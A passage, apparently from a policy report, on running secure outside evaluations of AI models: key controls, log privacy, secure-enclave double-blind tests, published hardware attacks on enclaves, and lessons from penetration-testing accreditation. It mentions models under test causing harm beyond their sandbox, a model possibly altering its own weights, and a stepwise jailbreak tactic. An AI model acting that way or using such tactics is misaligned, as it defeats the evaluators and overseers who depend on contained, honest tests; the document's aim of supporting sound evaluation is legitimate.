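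| Attack prompts the tester hasn't used yet | The tester | No fixed date | Try them on any developer's public models |
| Transcripts of successful attacks | Both sides | Both delete the text 30 days after the developer fixes the flaws | Repeat the attacks until the fix |

Suppose the test needs 20,000 queries of 2,000 tokens each, or 40 million tokens in total. Over ten working days, that is one million tokens per day for each of four researchers. Capping each researcher's daily key at 1.5 million tokens leaves room for busy days. A 24-hour key stolen at a random moment will work for another 12 hours on average, compared with a week for a key that lasts the whole fortnight. The thief can use at most 1.5 million tokens with the 24-hour key.

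Expiring keys won't help if the thief controls the computer that fetches the new ones, because the thief will get those too. So the login needs a physical device, and the developer must be able to close the whole account at any time, including nights and weekends. On day 14 the developer should also try each old key and login to make sure it fails, because a checklist that records only plans to close accounts would miss any that someone forgot to close.

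### Security at the tester's end

Controls on keys and accounts address misuse by people. They would not have prevented AISI's incident in July 2026, in which the testers were authorized to use the models and the models did the harm. A model that acts as an agent can stay on the developer's servers while its commands run on machines the tester has set up. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* is for running those commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which outside systems the model can reach. Testing an agent therefore requires the developer to keep the weights from leaving its servers and the tester to contain what the model does.

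On 1 October, AISI reported what it had changed since pausing its riskiest cyber tests. It had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time, which should shorten delays like the one that let July's activity continue for three days. It had also reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. The teams also worked on how AISI makes decisions about risk during a test.

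AISI describes the changes as a first phase, and they allowed it to resume most of its evaluations. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That standard is hard to meet in tests that imitate real attackers, who use the internet freely, so AISI may have to give up some realism.

Developers have also begun to look more closely at testers' environments. Anthropic now sets conditions for its testing partners, and CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI would assess outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

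### What the developer can learn from its logs

Testers object to logging because it shows the developer their questions, and the developer could then train the model on those questions. This could happen by accident if a team that routinely trains on API traffic forgot to exclude the tester's account. Shevlane left open how a developer could monitor users and still respect their privacy. The problem is worse for testers than for ordinary customers because the developer has a stake in the testers' results.

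The exposure matters more in some tests than in others. In a safeguard test, the tester normally hands over its successful attacks at the end so that the developer can fix the flaws, and needs secrecy mainly until then. A test of dangerous capabilities may use the same questions on every new model for years, so one leak can spoil all later comparisons.

Contracts can deal with part of the problem. A developer can agree to keep the tester's queries out of its training data, let only a few security staff read them, and delete them by a set date. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and timelines. These terms would probably prevent most careless reuse, because they give the developer's staff a definite rule to follow. They are weaker against deliberate cheating, because the tester can't see inside the developer's systems and a higher score next year might come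 from real improvement. A tester that hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to accuse the developer.

Contracts can also expose testers to legal risk. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government report, lists claims for breach of contract or for bypassing access controls among the main risks of outside testing. Hurel and colleagues therefore include legal protection for good-faith research among their contractual controls, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that secrecy clauses must not weaken whistleblower protections.

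A tester can do something without the developer's cooperation, which is to hold questions back. Suppose it divides 400 questions at random, uses 200 on this year's model, and keeps the rest off the developer's servers. Next year's model then gets 90% of the old questions right and 70% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.039

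The gap of 20 percentage points is about five times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has almost certainly trained on the old questions or on something close to them, though the gap doesn't show whether this was deliberate. This check uses up the new questions, so the tester will have to write more for the following year.

The developer could also log less, monitoring the number of queries, their timing and the addresses they came from, and sealing the text unless something raised an alarm. In the example above, this would probably expose a thief who logged in from a new place or used up the daily limit overnight, but not a dishonest tester who collected answers at a normal rate to build an imitation of the model.

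Someone other than the developer could hold the sealed text. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme, and Bucknall and Trager suggest a trusted organisation that stands between developers and researchers. Neither proposal is specifically about logs, but such an organisation could keep them and open them only on agreed grounds. It would need strong security because it would hold secrets from both sides. Secure enclaves may eventually do some of this work, so that neither side has to show its secrets to a third organisation.

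## Can secure hardware or cryptography replace trust?

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. In principle, a developer can load a secret model into it and a tester can load secret questions, without either seeing the other's material. The nonprofit OpenMined has organised two trials of this idea, in 2024 and 2026. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several ways of breaking the chips' protection.

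### What each side needs to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the underlying difficulty the mutual privacy problem. Let P stand for the information that one side wants to keep private and R for the information that it requires from the other. For a model's owner M and an evaluator E, the problem exists when:

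P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

With a closed model, the developer and the outside testers can each want to hide things that the other needs. A model with public weights avoids this problem because testers can download it and ask their questions on their own machines.

| Secret | Why its owner hides it | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's weights and activations | They are costly to produce, and a thief could copy the model | To run deeper tests |
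| Developer's design and training methods | Competitors could copy them | To explain odd results |
| Developer's training data | It may be valuable, personal or open to copyright claims | To tell whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer |
| Exact version of the model | It may reveal other details, or the developer may want to swap versions | To confirm that the public gets the model that was tested |
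| Tester's questions | The developer could train on them, and some contain dangerous information | To check that the tester stays within the agreed limits |
| Tester's methods and scoring | The developer could tune the model to the measure | To check the tester's conduct and help it test well |

Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to explain why a tester might hide its methods as well as its questions. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emissions controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

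Current methods protect testers the least, because testers usually send their questions to the developer's own servers. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one off the company's servers. Testers also have little power to demand better terms, because a developer that invites them voluntarily can call off the test. Most proposals for deeper access concentrate on protecting the model, and several assume that the developer can watch the whole test.

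One objection to keeping tests secret from developers is that it makes the tests worse. Anthropic staff wrote in 2023 that they could have helped ARC, the group now called METR, find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but would rather give testers more information and let them work independently, even if testers then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems right for questions a tester hopes to reuse, but less so for a search for jailbreaks.

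### How an enclave test works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure built on PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with data that its owner won't share. "Double-blind" here means the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't see the model.

**Agreeing on the code.** The developer supplies the program that runs the model, and the tester supplies the one that asks the questions and scores the answers. To help each other write these programs, the developer can provide a fake model and the tester can provide fake questions. Both sides then read the programs, and nothing runs until both approve. Since the programs may contain secrets, either side can hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, but not sending a message over the network.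 Both sides must trust their reviewers to notice a leak in the visible code, and that no combination of approved functions can cause one.

One side rents the computer and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege over it. Both sides check the machine from a distance using remote attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. Each side includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can answer with an old report, and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.

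A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved system included a login for administrators, the chip would correctly sign its fingerprint and an administrator could still get in. Outsiders therefore need to be able to read the source code, build the software themselves and get the same fingerprint. They must also trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed and because anyone who obtains the signing secrets can forge a report.

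**Sending the secrets.** The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions through encrypted connections that, in theory, only this enclave can decrypt. Both must trust that the connection ends in the enclave. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden casts doubt on this for a widely used type of connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker could show the customer a report from a genuine machine and divert the data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

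**Running the test.** The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on recent NVIDIA hardware, the protection extends to the GPUs and the links between them. At this stage, both sides must trust the chips to keep out whoever controls the server.

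The tester must also trust the developer to have loaded the right model. The fingerprints identify the software but not the weights, which are secret. The developer supplies them, and could supply a more cautious version than the one it sells. The enclave could fingerprint the weights too, but to compare that fingerprint with the public product, the tester would need equally reliable evidence of what the developer's ordinary servers are running.

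**Releasing the result.** The enclave sends the agreed output to one or both sides, as they have chosen, and shuts down. Both sides must trust that the output doesn't give away too much. A single score reveals little about the model or the questions, but a full set of answers reveals more. If only the developer received the score, it could test many versions and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer.

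The arrangement depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against the customer. That requires much less trust than relying on the developer's promise not to look, but it still depends on how companies behave.

### The 2024 pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's first trial of this approach, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The trial put neither organisation's real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose weights are public, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

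The procedure worked from start to finish. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what the computer should do. The hardware protection should slow a GPU by less than 5%, according to an NVIDIA estimate that the pilot's organisers cite.

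The pilot was far from a test of a frontier model. It used GPT-2, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while leading models have grown past a trillion. At one byte each, a trillion parameters would fill at least 13 GPUs of the H100's size, before counting the memory needed to run the model. Spreading a model over many GPUs also creates new ways to leak information, because the timing of messages between them may reveal something about the model's design. The pilot also asked only five questions, which is too few for a useful measurement because each one moves the score by 20 percentage points.

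The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture (how its parts fit together). That was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but a developer would normally keep its model's architecture secret. The pilot mainly showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it without either handing its files to the other.

### The Gemini evaluations of 2026

The first trial with real secrets came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private questions. Google had released this small, cheap model the year before.

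In one evaluation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI used them to test whether the model would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, or produce hate speech and encourage self-harm. In the other evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

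The AILuminate test ran on Google's own cloud, on one H100 attached to an Intel processor. In this test, the model's full answers left the enclave and went to the tester, AVERI, which decrypted them and had its staff judge them.

In their 2026 technical report, Trask and colleagues give no scores and don't state how many prompts the testers used. Readers learn that the method worked on a commercial model, but not how safely the model behaved. The co-authors come from the organisations that took part, including Google, AVERI and OpenMined, so the report isn't an outside check on the method.

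According to the report, the trial fell short of its design in several ways. Gemini's software relied on Google's private code, and replacing that code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that would handle its prompts, and the check against a list of approved functions did not cover all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, although its source code is public. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

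These gaps all favoured Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't read, and vouched for the machine. AVERI still had to trust Google, but its prompts were better protected than they would have been with an ordinary API, because someone at Google would have had to defeat the system deliberately to get at them.

The enclave is probably most useful for preventing accidental training on test questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. If the questions never appear in a log that the developer can read, its staff can't train on them by mistake.

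A larger trial would need groups of protected machines working together, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power, as in 2024. In March 2026 the US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards.

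### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have broken the protections on both types of processor used in these trials, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Some of the attacks require physical access to the server, but others require only control of its software, which a cloud company already has.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, is a physical attack in which the attacker places a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The attacker must also have taken over the core of the operating system. The work takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The device records encrypted data on its way to memory. Because the same data can produce the same encrypted pattern, the attacker can build a dictionary that translates patterns back into the original values. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could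 extract the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker run AI work outside the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs while appearing to run it inside. A tester who checked the attestation report properly could still send their questions to an unprotected machine.

The DDRop attack, published in September 2026, makes some writes to memory disappear without needing to read the encrypted data. The processor later reads an old value and treats it as current, because the encryption on these servers doesn't check that data is up to date. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used the attack on Intel's system to switch a protected machine into debug mode and forge its attestation report. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to insert a circuit board, which costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential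 Computing*.

Intel and AMD don't plan to defend against this kind of interference. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no fix. This position is defensible if the threat is a remote hacker, because data centres have guards and locked doors. It is weaker if the customer bought the protection to avoid having to trust the data centre. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop an earlier interposer attack called Battering RAM, says an attacker might reach a server through maintenance staff or government surveillance. It also says that the attack leaves no trace and that the weakness is hard to fix because it is in the hardware's design.

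The manufacturers do fix flaws that software alone can exploit. AMD told SecurityWeek that patches for StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026, had been available for its server chips since July 2025. AMD rated the flaw as low severity. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. It needed no physical access and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware.

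A related attack, described in XCA's *Mior* (2026), followed within months. Like Fabricked, it misdirects traffic inside the AMD chip so that memory protections never start properly, and it can also forge reports. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers, and of the BIOS, the program that starts the machine. AMD issued firmware dated 12 August, and in November The Hacker News reported that server makers would get a further update in December. Once a fix exists, customers can refuse to use a machine whose report shows old firmware, but they have no such defence against a flaw that AMD hasn't yet learned about.

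Researchers carried out all these attacks as demonstrations. How much they matter for AI testing depends on who owns the server. If the developer owns it, as in the Gemini trial, the attacks could expose the tester's questions. But the developer would have to tamper with its own data centre to read a few thousand prompts, and would face a scandal if anyone found out. If the tester owns it, the attacks could expose the model's weights, which are worth far more to a thief. Developers would be unwise to load their best models into an enclave at a small tester's office. A cloud company with no stake in the model or the test is a better host for both sides, though it still has the access that the attacks require.

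### Fixed questions and open-ended attacks

Enclaves suit a fixed set of questions because both sides can agree beforehand on which program will run, how many questions it will send to the model and what output will leave the enclave. The tester doesn't need to intervene during the run.

By contrast, a person looking for a jailbreak chooses each prompt based on the model's last answer, so nobody can approve the prompts in advance. A tester might ask for dangerous instructions, notice that the model refuses but mentions a fictional example, and continue with a story. If the search takes 200 exchanges and each needs a new approval, then at 28 minutes each, as in the 2024 pilot, the total is about 93 hours.

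The two sides could instead approve a simple chat program once and let the tester use it over an encrypted connection. The tester could then read each answer before deciding what to ask next. But the developer would be letting a stranger hold a long private conversation with its model, perhaps a version with reduced safeguards, and could not see whether the tester was collecting weapons instructions or data to train an imitation of the model.

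A possible compromise is an automated attacker: the tester could load a second model into the enclave to write the prompts, read the answers and try again without a human. The attack could then adapt to the answers inside the enclave, but the second model would need its own memory and its own approved code. The test would also lose the human tester's judgement about which strange answers are worth following.

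An enclave should have no open route to the internet. This isolation would have helped in the exercises where models broke into real companies, but it complicates hacking tests of AI agents, which need target machines. These would have to run inside the enclave too or connect to it through a narrow, approved channel. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also stop a model that tried to alter its own software or weights, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the attestation that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes measures the software at launch, so catching a later change would require further checks during the test.

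### What a mathematical proof could add

Cryptography offers a way to check a result without trusting a chip. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secrets behind it. To use one in an evaluation, the developer first publishes C, a fingerprint of its secret weights W. After running the model on a set of questions Q, it publishes the score s with a proof that it knows weights for which:

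fingerprint(W) = C and score(W, Q) = s

Anyone can check the proof without seeing W. The developer can't invent a better score or use another model for the test, because the proof would fail. If the developer later proved that its public service used weights with the same fingerprint, customers would also know they were getting the tested model.

The proof is slow to produce because it has to cover all of the model's arithmetic. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁷ operations to write 500-token answers to 1,000 questions. A processor that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 100 seconds. If proving each operation took 1,000 times as much work as doing it, the proof would take about 28 hours. At 100,000 times as much, it would take nearly four months. These multiples are illustrative, and the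 real one depends on the model and the method of proof. An enclave avoids this extra work because the chip only signs a statement about the software it ran, but the reader must then trust the chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs also do little for the tester so far. Bucknall and colleagues note that two proposals from 2024, by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, let the developer see the whole audit. A proof that the developer had not logged the tester's questions would be more useful to testers, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work towards one.

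Neither a cryptographic proof nor an attestation report can show that a test was a good one. Suppose a tester asks a model 20 direct questions about making nerve agents, and it refuses them all. The developer could prove that the model scored 100%, even though a simple jailbreak might have worked on the first attempt. To judge what the score means, someone competent still has to examine the questions and how the tester chose them.

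## How does penetration testing decide whom to trust?

Enclaves and proofs can protect secrets during a test, but a developer still has to judge whether the people asking for access are skilled and honest. Organisations that hire outsiders to break into their computers and buildings have made the same judgement for decades. In a penetration test, the client authorises an attack to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester may start with a plan of the client's network, may collect working passwords during the test, and finishes by writing a report on how to break in.

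Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for firms that test government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure, as NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* explains. CREST, an international industry body that accredits security firms, has more than 500 member companies. Financial regulators have added stricter rules for simulated attacks on banks. Together, these schemes check a tester's skill, the firm's conduct, its staff's personal backgrounds, and the firm's ability to pay for damage. A tester can pass one check and fail another, as when a skilled hacker has a conviction for fraud or an honest one crashes a payment system.

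### Four separate checks

Testers usually demonstrate their skill through examinations and professional titles. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the leader of a test to hold a "Principal" title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, and the other testers to hold the lower "Practitioner" title. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, the deadlines for holding these titles were March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for everyone else. CHECK also allows only people registered with NCSC to join a test team, which prevents a firm from advertising one tester's title and sending another tester.

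A tester's title shows general competence, but not necessarily competence with the client's technology. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns that NCSC has not assessed any member's ability to analyse specialised equipment, such as industrial control systems, and tells buyers to verify suppliers' claims. A developer should be equally careful when hiring a network specialist to look for jailbreaks in a language model.

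Accreditation covers the firm's conduct. CREST sets requirements for a member's operating procedures, staff, approach to testing and data security. Under CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024), members must also behave as they said they would when they applied, and their staff must follow the code's intention as well as its letter. Most of this evidence comes from the applicant. CHECK also covers finished work. To join, a firm must submit two recent test reports by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme, and NCSC then samples members' work at random through the year. These checks give a client more evidence than a certificate like METR's SOC 2 Type I, which covers only the design of controls.

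Background checks are meant to find reasons to distrust someone. Every CHECK tester needs security clearance, which involves government vetting, and NCSC also checks whether the firm or its officers have convictions for offences such as fraud or tax evasion. But NCSC doesn't sponsor all the clearances, so it tells customers to confirm that each one is valid. It also says that its other checks describe the risk only on the day it makes them, and that CHECK membership doesn't guarantee a firm is safe to use. A background check also can't identify someone who hasn't done anything wrong yet or hasn't been caught.

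Insurance and credit checks deal with what happens after an accident. Suppose a testing firm with £200,000 in the bank crashes a client's payment system and causes £5 million of losses. If the firm is uninsured, the client can recover only a small part of its losses. If the firm has a £5 million policy, the client may recover all of them, provided the insurer accepts the claim. NCSC checks a firm's credit rating when it joins CHECK, though a poor rating doesn't automatically exclude it. Insurance works best for losses that money can repair, and a payout won't recover a stolen copy of a model's weights.

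### Attacking a working bank

The most detailed rules apply to threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to attack a particular bank. These tests cover the bank's staff and procedures as well as its computers, whereas an ordinary test often examines a single system. The testers also attack the live systems customers use, which they could crash or corrupt.

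The Bank of England's scheme for threat-led penetration tests, CBEST, and the European framework, TIBER-EU, predate the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). MDSec, a security firm, describes DORA as a common standard with a broader remit. FMA's *DORA*, from the Austrian financial regulator, says that institutions classed as critical should expect a threat-led test every three years. DORA sets out the rules for the tests in Article 26 and for the testers in Article 27.

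The text of Article 27 published by Hannes Snellman, a law firm, lists five requirements. Testers must:

- be highly suitable and reputable
- have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming
- hold certification from an accreditation body in an EU country, or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework
- supply an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, including how they protect the bank's confidential information
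- carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence

"Highly suitable" is vague, so the technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) put numbers on some of these requirements. The standards follow TIBER-EU's method and set rules for banks that want to use their own staff.

| | Outside testers | The bank's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Team | A manager and at least two testers | A test lead and at least two others |
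| Experience | Five years for the manager and two for each tester | At least the past 12 months employed by the bank or its group's technology company |
| Past work | Five references, and five earlier assignments across the team | No fixed number, but the bank must have criteria for competence |
| Evidence of skill | Detailed CVs and copies of certificates | A bank policy that includes training in penetration testing |
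| Regulator's role | Can stop the bank from hiring them | Must approve their use and check for conflicts of interest |

These numbers are easy to check but don't measure skill directly. The standards count the team's assignments together, so one experienced member could apparently have done all five.

DORA's general requirements, including insurance, apply to internal testers too, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*. The company that gathers intelligence on likely attackers must always be external. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must use external testers every time. Other institutions must use them for at least one test in three, and a mixed team counts as internal. With a test every three years, one of these institutions could go nine years between tests by a fully external team.

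The standards also try to stop firms from assessing their own work. If one company supplies both the intelligence and the testers, it must keep the two groups of staff apart. Testers also can't work for an intelligence provider that is simultaneously helping to defend the bank.

In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find testers who meet the standards may hire others if it reduces the added risk and records how. The exception also covers the standards' insurance rule, but DORA itself requires insurance, so presumably a bank can't hire testers without it. The regulator can block the contract if it thinks the exception doesn't apply.

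### Who knows about the test

The European Commission's standards keep a bank's defenders (the "blue team") from knowing that the attackers (the "red team") are coming, because knowing would make them unusually alert. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test. Its members must be senior enough to reach the management board, and everyone involved refers to the test by a code name where possible.

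The regulator assigns at least two test managers, who approve the targets and the plan of attack. They and the control team receive weekly progress reports. The standards discourage regulators from letting these managers supervise the same bank during the test. This should make the bank more willing to treat the test as a chance to learn, since the people who see its defences fail aren't also supervising it.

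The bank's control team knows about the test, so if the defenders spot the intruder and prepare to shut down payments, the team can step in before the response does more damage than the attack. It can then propose a way to continue the test in secret, which the test managers must approve.

When testers get stuck, the control team can also give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network. Real criminals might spend a year getting past the first barrier, which is longer than testers have. Anthropic gave government testers a similar head start by providing models with reduced safeguards.

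After roughly four weeks of intelligence gathering, the attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, far longer than outside testers of AI models usually get. The attackers then have four weeks to write their report, and within ten weeks they and the defenders go through the attack together step by step. The bank must produce a plan to fix each weakness. The regulator then issues an attestation that records the dates, what the testers covered and whether they were internal. It gives no grade, so a bank can't present it as proof of good security.

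### What counts as permission

Much of what a penetration tester does would be a crime without permission. A contract gives the general permission, and the rules of engagement set out what the testers may attack, how and when. Testers who enter buildings also carry a letter of authorisation to show anyone who catches them.

CHECK requires a meeting to agree these limits. Everyone responsible for a relevant risk must take part, along with technical staff who know where the client's systems end and someone else's begin. The testers describe their tools so the client can judge whether the tools are safe. If the client considers a system too important to attack, the testers assess it indirectly, for example by comparing its software version with lists of known flaws. The testers must tell the client if they think a requested test won't be useful, and record that advice in the report if the client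 goes ahead anyway.

Under the EU standards, the plan of attack lists forbidden techniques and the ethical limits on deceiving staff. The head of the control team and the test managers must approve any later change of target. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or essential services. The testers must also have kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. Similar controls could have helped in Irregular's exercises.

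Testers and clients need to be able to reach each other in an emergency. Each CHECK test has a named leader whom the client can contact throughout, and the client names its own contacts before the test starts.

Penetration testers collect data that an attacker could use, so rules govern how they handle it. CHECK testers may take sensitive data off the client's network only if it will form part of the report, and the report can't contain passwords or personal information. Once the client confirms it has received the report, the firm must erase the test data or move it to a secure store for as long as the law requires. The firm also removes whatever it left on the client's systems, as far as possible, and reminds the client to check. In EU bank tests, the testers must tell the bank which accounts they compromised and securely delete the stolen passwords and keys.

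### The arrest at an Iowa courthouse

In September 2019, two American testers went to jail even though they had a contract, rules of engagement and a signed letter. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire Labs, a Colorado security firm that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its computers and buildings. The administration's head of information technology had signed the contract in May, according to the Associated Press (2019).

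KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), from the testers' later lawsuit, adds that the rules permitted lockpicking and night-time entry at named sites, including the Dallas County Courthouse. The client also asked the testers not to warn the local police.

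Soon after midnight on 11 September, the testers found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it so that it locked, then opened it again by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack. The alarm went off and they waited for the police. Six officers came and read the letter, and a sergeant phoned one of the court officials who had signed it. The official said he thought the letter covered the situation, and a deputy told the testers they could leave.

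Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He said the building belonged to the county, not to the courts, and within about two minutes he had told his deputies the men were going to jail. This account comes mainly from the testers' filing, which cites police video for much of it. KrebsOnSecurity quotes a less favourable version from Ars Technica, in which one contact on the letter didn't answer and another said he didn't believe the men had permission to break in. Leonard also thought opening the door with a tool broke the rule against forcing doors.

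The testers spent about 20 hours in jail on burglary charges. The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on 30 January 2020.

The court system hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found that the contract was ambiguous and the oversight poor, but that neither the court administrators nor Coalfire had meant to deceive anyone, the Associated Press reported. The state courts appeared to control security in the parts of county courthouses they oversee, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether their authority went further. The letter may therefore have validly authorized testing in a courtroom, but it was unclear whether it covered the building's front door.

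Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm hadn't understood what the state owned and what the county owned. Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing company, put more of the blame on firms like Coalfire, which he thought should teach clients about such pitfalls. Both have a point, because the client may not have had the power to give permission, but Coalfire, as the professional tester, was better placed to ask who owned the building.

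McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on telling the police before future tests of public bodies. That would make arrests less likely, but it would spoil any test of how the police respond. As a compromise modelled on the EU's control team, the client could have told the sheriff about the test and asked him not to tell his deputies. He would probably have objected, but he would have done so before anyone entered the building.

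Iowa's chief justice took a stricter approach. He banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers, and required a lawyer to review every testing contract. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, the two testers argue that such restrictions leave weaknesses undiscovered.

The testers sued the county and the sheriff. The county replied that the arrest was lawful because the state court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned courthouse (Iowa Capital Dispatch, 2023). The two sides settled on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest. The defendants agreed to pay $600,000 and the testers agreed to drop the lawsuit, according to their lawyer's announcement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

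The settlement is an agreement between the parties and doesn't decide who could authorise entry, so the testers overstate it when they say it confirms their work was authorised. The court system that issued the letter wasn't a defendant, and Diaz says state law gives it immunity. A letter of authorisation may therefore leave the testers with most of the legal risk if the client turns out to be wrong about its authority.

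AI developers can have the same problem. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud can authorise an attack on the model, but needs the cloud company's consent before anyone attacks the servers.

### Does accreditation make tests better or safer?

The schemes' own documents offer little evidence on whether their rules work. NCSC's buyer's guide describes what NCSC checks but gives no figures on whether CHECK members find more flaws or cause fewer accidents than other firms. NCSC may be well placed to judge the quality of members' work, because they must send it their reports on systems classified below Secret. But it shares each assessment only with the firm concerned, so customers can't use the assessments to compare suppliers. The European Commission cites experience with TIBER-EU to justify particular rules, such as the 12-week minimum, but it gives no figures either.

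Comparing accredited firms with other firms could mislead. If accredited firms found 12 of 15 known flaws in a system and the others found nine, the reason might be that better firms apply for accreditation. A fairer study would test the same firms before and after accreditation. Researchers could plant the flaws themselves, as Marks and colleagues did with AI models, so they would know what each team missed.

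Showing that accreditation prevents serious accidents would be harder, because these are presumably rare. Suppose one test in 1,000 by unaccredited firms causes a serious accident, and accreditation halves that rate. A study would need about 47,000 tests by accredited firms and as many by unaccredited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

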